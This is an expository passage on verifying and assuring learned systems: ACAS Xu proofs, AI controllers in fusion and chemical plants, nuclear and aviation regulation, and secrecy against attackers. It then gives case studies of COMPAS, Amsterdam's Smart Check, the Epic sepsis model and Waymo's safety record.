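Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a neural network itself. The best-known example is a set of networks made for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table, and together they take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

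In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks. Each network has 300 hidden units, and each unit outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Once we know which units output zero, the network is a linear formula that a computer can analyse exactly. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex splits the problem into cases only where it has to, and rules out large groups of combinations at once.

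Katz and colleagues proved that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, one of the networks always advises a strong right turn. The proof covers every input in the range they specified, which testing could not do. They also found an input for which another network's advice broke one of the rules they were checking. The proofs give engineers certainty about particular behaviour without explaining how the network produces it.

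However, a proof about one piece of advice doesn't establish that the aircraft will avoid each other. Every turn changes their positions, and the network then gives new advice. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole sequence. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flew in a straight line. They still found situations in which the networks led to a collision. (The networks imitated an early prototype, so this doesn't show a fault in the systems that aircraft now carry.)

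Verification can also fail because many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors could make a network misclassify images that a verification program had certified as safe.

Networks that process camera images or language are also much larger than those for ACAS Xu. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as infeasible, and recommends Simplex as a practical addition to proofs and tests.

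### Learned controllers in operation

In February 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled a Swiss tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. The network adjusted the machine's 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It had learned in a simulator through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. It formed the plasma into several shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

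The researchers trained the network to avoid conditions in which they knew the simulator was inaccurate. As with the blocked pipes in the tank, the problem was a difference between the model and the real machine. In 2023 DeepMind reported changes to the training that made control of the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used a learned controller on an American tokamak to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it.

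These experiments provide little evidence about the safety of a power station. The Swiss machine can hold a plasma for only about three seconds at a time. If control fails, the plasma cools and the reaction ends, whereas the chemical reaction in the tank would speed up. Losing control can still damage a large tokamak, but a failed experiment in a small one usually delays the researchers by little more than a few minutes.

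Learned controllers have longer records in chemical plants. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, reports that a controller trained by reinforcement learning ran a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant. The column separates liquids by their boiling points, and experienced staff had previously adjusted its valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't manage the task. The first test lasted 35 days, and after maintenance the controller ran for most of the following year. Yokogawa says it used 40% less steam than manual control, coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and caused no observed problems. ENEOS Materials then adopted it permanently.

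By the rule of three, a clean record of 840 hours shows only that problems occur less than about once in 280 hours. A full year without problems would lower that limit to about once in four months. This may be enough for a controller that saves steam, but it is nowhere near enough for equipment that has to prevent an explosion.

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers work together there to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, connecting them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. In November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) began selling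 a version of its main plant control system with AI functions as standard.

All these figures come from the supplier. They are good evidence that learned controllers can be useful in industry. But neither the 2023 nor the 2025 announcement gives the number of times the safety functions or staff had to intervene, which would be a better indication of the risk than the steam savings.

Nuclear operators have been more cautious. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test on PUR-1, a reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. A reinforcement learning model running on computers in Idaho moved an auxiliary control rod to keep the reactor's power steady, and the reactor's own safety system could overrule it at any time. PUR-1's licence limits it to one kilowatt of heat, according to Energy Central's *Tiny but Mighty,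 This Reactor's Controls Are Entirely Digital*, while a power reactor produces millions of times more.

Most American power reactors use AI for work other than control, mainly searching records and helping with paperwork. *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a report that the operators of nearly all 94 reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and that most had accepted. The chief executive of Atomic Canyon, which supplies one of the tools, told reporters that he did not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term (IT之家, 2026). Some researchers want to go further. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes a plan presented by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in July 2026 for AI to manage reactors from design to decommissioning.

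### What regulators ask for

In their 2024 paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. A program that helps engineers design safety equipment could do great harm, but people have time to check its work. A program that controls a reactor may act before anyone can check it, so the regulators say that either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to deal with its failures.

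The regulators favour the simplest technology that can do the job, because engineers can then understand more of the ways it might fail. They also suggest using conventional systems to limit an AI component's inputs and outputs. If every permitted output is safe, people can trust the overall design rather than the AI. This approach is close to runtime assurance, and it means the regulators don't require transparency for every use. They don't rule out AI control of plants or opaque models, but they think AI would be very hard to justify where failure could be catastrophic.

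One of their examples shows how an AI system can do harm without controlling anything. The system analyzes maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each time the protection system has to shut the reactor down. This raises the first figure in the accident calculation, even though the protection system works as well as before. A company that classified the program as office software might never consider it in the safety case.

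The regulators also doubt that human supervision is enough. Operators may distrust an AI system and second-guess it, or they may get so used to its being right that they stop watching it and would be a poor backup if it failed.

The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and if one of the three countries accepts a use of AI, the others need not follow. In the same month, the American regulator, the NRC, held a public workshop on whether its existing rules fit AI (*Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*).

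Aviation regulators in Europe have gone further towards binding rules. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the requirements cover transparency and human oversight and don't depend on the type of technology. EASA's approach also requires developers to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate, so that users know when those conditions aren't met.

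EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with people (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It leaves more independent systems (Level 3) for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. So the rules are most developed for systems with a person who can use an explanation, such as a pilot deciding whether to follow a recommendation. If a controller acts thousands of times a second, nobody could read its explanations in time, and transparency would help only the engineers who design the system or investigate it afterwards.

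### Whether secrecy makes a plant safer

Plant operators have a stronger argument for secrecy than lenders do, because an attack on a plant could kill people, whereas someone who games a credit score may get a loan they can't repay. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and its makers clearly knew a great deal about the equipment there.

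The classic argument on the other side comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key should be secret, because an army can replace a stolen key in a day but can't easily replace its whole system. Security engineers have since applied this principle widely, adding that experts can find and fix flaws in a published design, while a secret one may have flaws that only an attacker has looked for.

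In 2017, malware called Triton reached the protection system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, even though the system's maker had never published its communication protocol. Investigators concluded that the attackers had probably reverse-engineered the protocol. The plant shut down safely, apparently because of a mistake in the malware.

Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to apply to a neural network, which has no key. Its weaknesses are spread through its weights, so an operator who learns that someone has copied the weights can't remove the weaknesses by changing a few numbers. Retraining takes time, and the new network may have many of the same weaknesses.

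Experiments on the board game Go suggest how much an attacker can gain from access to its target. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a neural-network player stronger than any human. Their program could play against KataGo without limit and consult KataGo's network. Weak amateurs could beat the program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo because it had found a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. Against another strong program that it had not trained on, it won only about 6%.

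Hiding a network's weights doesn't stop attackers from fooling it. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported that a commercial image classifier had misread 84% of the pictures they had altered to fool it, though they could see only its answers. Public testing also shows when a defence is weaker than its designers thought. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues tested nine recently published defences against altered images and defeated seven of them wholly or partly.

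Secrecy can make an attack harder, particularly if the operator also limits how often outsiders can observe the system. But the safety case can't depend on secrecy, because nobody can prove that an attacker doesn't know something. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect AI to give attackers even more openings than conventional software does, for example through its training data.

Runtime assurance lets an operator follow Kerckhoffs's principle. The guarantee at the tank holds whatever commands the neural network sends, even if an attacker has taken it over. The operator could publish the 190 °C threshold and the network's weights without letting that attacker push the tank past 200 °C. The attacker could still trigger the fallback repeatedly, which would cost the company money. The guarantee would fail if the attacker could change the monitor's sensor readings or program, so operators need to protect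 the monitor much more carefully than the network. Attackers have already targeted a plant's safety controllers, in the Triton attack.

### Disclosure to inspectors

Regulators usually deal with the conflict by letting inspectors see what the public can't. American law, for example, restricts access to detailed information about how nuclear plants are guarded. This is the same idea as disclosing different things about a credit model to different audiences. Much is still public, though. Atomic Canyon built its assistant after downloading 53 million pages from the American nuclear regulator, according to IT之家.

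Giving inspectors access solves secrecy but does little about opacity, because they can't follow a neural controller's decisions any better than the company's engineers can. They can check the monitor, the fallback, the assumptions behind the switching margin and the test records, and for a small network they can also ask for proofs. A company that uses an opaque controller therefore has good reason to keep these other parts simple enough for inspectors to understand.

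The public has to trust regulators to do their job properly, and regulators have sometimes failed. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted that it had falsified safety records at its nuclear plants for years. A contractor's inspector had reported problems to the Japanese regulator two years earlier, and the regulator had given his name to the company. After the disaster at the company's Fukushima plant, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators.

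Secrecy can also keep outside researchers from finding faults that the inspectors missed. Bak and Tran could find the collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype because the networks were freely available and researchers around the world had studied them for years. If the networks had been available only to the manufacturer and a regulator, the proofs about individual pieces of advice might have seemed reassuring enough.

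An operator can give the public some of the information it needs without helping an attacker much. It could publish how often the monitor took over from the learned controller, how often the protection system shut the plant down, and whether either ever failed. People living near the tank could then see whether takeovers were rare and whether they became more common after the company retrained its network.

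## What happened with deployed systems in courts, welfare, medicine and road traffic

Outsiders have examined the records of some systems that affect people's freedom, income or safety, including a risk score in American courts, a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam, a sepsis alarm in American hospitals and Waymo's driverless cars. The makers of the court score and the sepsis alarm kept secret how they worked. Amsterdam chose a readable model and let outsiders study it. Waymo's cars rely on neural networks that nobody can fully understand.

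### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to offend again. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, a Wisconsin judge cited a high COMPAS rating when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he drove it only afterwards.

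Loomis appealed, and a lower court asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court whether using the score had violated his right to due process, either because its secrecy kept him from challenging its scientific validity or because it took gender into account. In July 2016 the court ruled 7–0 against him. It reasoned that the judge had also relied on independent factors, and that Loomis could check the facts about himself that went into the score. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing.

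The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required that it come with written warnings. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports that the warnings must mention that the method is proprietary and that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017. *Algorithmic Injustice*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect Loomis's rights.

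The warnings probably don't help judges much, because they are attached to every COMPAS score and a judge can't use them to tell which scores are wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, by contrast, a warning helped people because it described what was odd about a specific apartment.

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica had published an analysis of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It didn't have the formula, but it obtained the scores through a public records request and looked up who was later charged with new crimes. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that the tool was also more likely to falsely identify white people as low risk.

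Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. Of the people rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why, with a formula that links the two kinds of fairness:

false alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × d

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and d is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. Suppose that v and d are both 60% in two groups of 1,000 people each, but 500 people reoffend in one group and 300 in the other.

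| | Group with 500 reoffenders | Group with 300 reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Other people flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% (200 of 500) | 17% (120 of 700) |

The people the score flags are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but those who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other. Any imperfect score has this problem when the groups reoffend at different rates, whether its formula is secret or published. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. The recorded rates may also be misleading, because police may arrest people from one group more readily for the same behaviour.

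Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that the secret COMPAS formula predicted reoffending no better than people recruited online. Greater accuracy might have made the secrecy easier to defend. The recruits read short descriptions of 1,000 of the Florida defendants. The majority view of each group of 20 people was right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A weighted formula using only age and number of previous convictions also did about as well as COMPAS, which collects 137 pieces of information. Equivant replied that its risk score uses only six of the 137, a claim outsiders couldn't check.

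How well people did depended on the set-up. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reported nearly identical results under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when people weren't told after each case whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such feedback. The experiments suggest that a court could publish its scoring method and lose little accuracy, but they don't show that courts would do better without a statistical score. Defendants could hardly game a published method, since they can't change their age or past convictions.

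### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid the faults that people had criticised in systems like COMPAS. The Netherlands had particular reason to be careful, because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly based on a risk model that used foreign nationality as a risk factor.

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* says the model used municipal records of applicants' addresses, family, income, assets and earlier claims. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, it was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that people can read as a set of curves, with 15 inputs that the city considered non-sensitive. The city also listed it in the Dutch government's public register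 of algorithms. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, cites three assessments of the model's effects, including one on privacy and one on human rights.

In testing, the model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The city corrected it by reweighing the training data, the method that narrowed the gap between groups in Alcarva's lending study. It then piloted the model on real applications in 2023. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the pilot still showed biases, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system. The Digital Speaker adds that the corrected model also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals too often, so the correction seems to have partly reversed the bias.

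A readable model can have this fault because its curves show how each fact changes the score, but not how many honest people in each group the fact applies to. Suppose the model adds points for a recent change of household, which applies to 20% of honest women who apply and 10% of honest men. Staff could understand that curve and still not know that it would cast suspicion on twice as large a share of honest women as of honest men. To know that, they would need data on who applies and which applications turn out to be honest. The applicants in the pilot may also have differed from those in the old investigations, which were not a random sample.

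This case shows that readability does not ensure fairness. It doesn't show that an opaque model would have done better, because the city didn't run one for comparison. Ending Smart Check also doesn't mean that Amsterdam now treats applicants fairly, since staff still choose whom to investigate and may be biased themselves.

One clear benefit of the city's openness was that other governments could learn from the failure. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story in detail, largely because the city cooperated with the journalists. The openness may have done less to reassure the people Smart Check would have assessed. The Max Planck Society describes a study in which even a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly and didn't overcome their basic opposition.

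### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis can kill within hours or days, and early treatment helps, so hospitals want to know which patients are developing it. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, offered hospitals a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although Epic hadn't published the details.

The University of Michigan's hospital compared the model's scores with its own records. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 27,697 patients who had stayed in hospital 38,455 times. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert level that Epic recommended, the results were:

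| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. A nurse who noticed that most alerts were false would have good reason to ignore them.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis only from the codes hospitals use to bill for treatment, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. So a developer can report an accurate figure that is of little use for judging whether the tool will help a hospital's patients.

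The model was a form of logistic regression, so it was not inherently opaque. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A doctor who saw that on a list of inputs could have objected that the model was partly predicting what her colleagues already suspected. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan measured how much this mattered. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The figure was 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only predictions made before the doctor ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected infection.

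One hospital's results might not apply elsewhere, so other researchers studied the Epic sepsis model across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Its accuracy varied from hospital to hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model was less accurate in hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, which are arguably the hospitals that needed it most.

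Epic released a revised version in 2022 that used a different definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' orders. The company also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but local training gives each hospital a slightly different model. Good results in Michigan would then be only weak evidence about a hospital in Texas, so each hospital would have to do its own testing.

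### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. The cars rely largely on neural networks to recognise what is on the road and choose how to move. Passengers can't inspect these networks, and even Waymo's engineers can't read them to find a rule for when the car will brake. The argument for trusting the cars therefore depends heavily on how often they crash.

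The latest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury figure to compensate. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (87% to 99%).

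Waymo has since updated the figures on its website using the same methods. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% figure is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. A standard calculation for rare events gives a range of roughly 85% to 99% for the true reduction, which is much narrower than the range in the journal article.

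The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and other irrelevant cases. This left 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies. Until June 2025, driverless car companies had to report even scratches that other drivers wouldn't mention, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Their answer was yes or possibly for 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. The table gives Waymo's crashes per mile divided by those of human drivers, so 1 means no difference.

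| Crashes | Number for Waymo | Ratio to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a known, non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Running into the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall reduction of 68% is too large to be chance, but the figure for cyclists is so uncertain that Waymo could be much better or much worse than human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but about the same in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little.

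### Objections to the comparison

Teoh and colleagues point out that a car with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a careful, sober driver might do nearly as well as Waymo, or even better.

Waymo's cars may also drive on different roads from human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the researchers couldn't correct for this. Waymo's adjustment for districts accounts for part of the difference in roads, and the reduction in crashes is so large that slower roads are unlikely to explain all of it.

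Waymo's cars also drive empty between passengers, when nobody inside can be injured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect of this across several companies' driverless cars, using only crashes above a certain severity. Someone was injured in 66% of the human drivers' crashes, 28% of all the driverless cars' crashes and 44% of those in which the driverless car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. But these figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82% too.

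A less obvious weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded location of the damage indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7 of them, apparently because it followed the company's account. Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions to decide which crashes counted, though they read them with this sort of problem in mind and found that the police had been involved far more often in the crashes they counted than in the others.

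Waymo's results are no evidence about other companies' driverless cars. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that nobody can work out crash rates for the companies that don't. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage. Cruise, a competitor, stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

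Fatal crashes are too rare to tell yet whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer of them than human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash every 45 million miles, so they would have had about six over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed some 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it did better. But its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Even if a fleet had two fatal crashes where human drivers would have had six, the difference could be luck.

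The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo says separating them would leave too few miles for each. It relies on a separate safety case, as chemical plants do, to decide whether a new version is ready, and says it uses the crash figures only to check that decision afterwards.

### Recalls and the freeway ban

A fleet of cars can have an excellent crash rate while repeatedly doing something dangerous that hasn't yet led to a crash. In 2025, bus cameras in an Austin school district showed Waymo's cars repeatedly and illegally passing buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo issued a recall, which it carried out by sending the cars a software update. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the federal road safety agency began examining whether the update had failed.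 Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

If the car stopped for school buses because of a written rule, an engineer could read the rule and see what the update had changed. With learned driving, the engineer has to test whether the new version stops for buses in rain, at dusk or behind a parked van. Waymo presumably did a lot of testing, but evidently not enough.

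In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove past signs that closed a freeway ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, after a series of such incidents, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of him.

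Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. But no one could have foreseen the incidents from its published safety record, because all the comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways. A passenger who had read that Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes might reasonably have assumed that the figure covered freeway trips.

Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. To judge the car's driving, they need to know what it detected, when it braked and whether a careful human driver would have slowed down earlier. They can learn much of this from the car's sensor recordings, even if nobody can explain its neural networks' calculations.

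### How outsiders found the faults

In all four cases, the most useful evidence came from measuring how often the system went wrong, which didn't require seeing the model's formula or weights. It did require data, and access to that data differed. ProPublica used Florida's public records law. Michigan's researchers worked in a hospital that had the model's scores and the patients' records. Amsterdam measured its own model and published the results. Waymo's critics and supporters both use crash reports that the federal government requires and mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. A bank's customers have no such access to loan records, so it took a regulator to investigate the Apple Card.

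Publishing the mechanism would have helped most with the Epic model, since doctors could have questioned its use of antibiotic orders before any hospital switched it on. Loomis's lawyers could have seen how much his gender and age had counted and argued that this was wrong, however accurate the score was on average. The city already had that kind of transparency for Smart Check and still needed the pilot. Publishing every weight in Waymo's networks would not help a passenger decide whether to get in, although researchers might find faults in the networks, as they did with the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

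How well a system was measured mattered as much as who measured it. Epic had tested its model against billing codes, using predictions made too late in the patient's illness. COMPAS passed Northpointe's test of fairness and failed ProPublica's. Waymo has by far the strongest evidence of the four, partly because crashes are easier to recognise than sepsis or welfare fraud, and partly because its cars meet many ordinary hazards every day. Even so, the problem with buses came to light only through a school district's cameras.

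These four cases were chosen for their contrasts, so they can't show how often secret, readable or opaque systems fail. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because researchers can write only about systems whose results they can get. If a hospital never checks its sepsis alarm against patient records, a failure as bad as the one in Michigan could go unreported for years.
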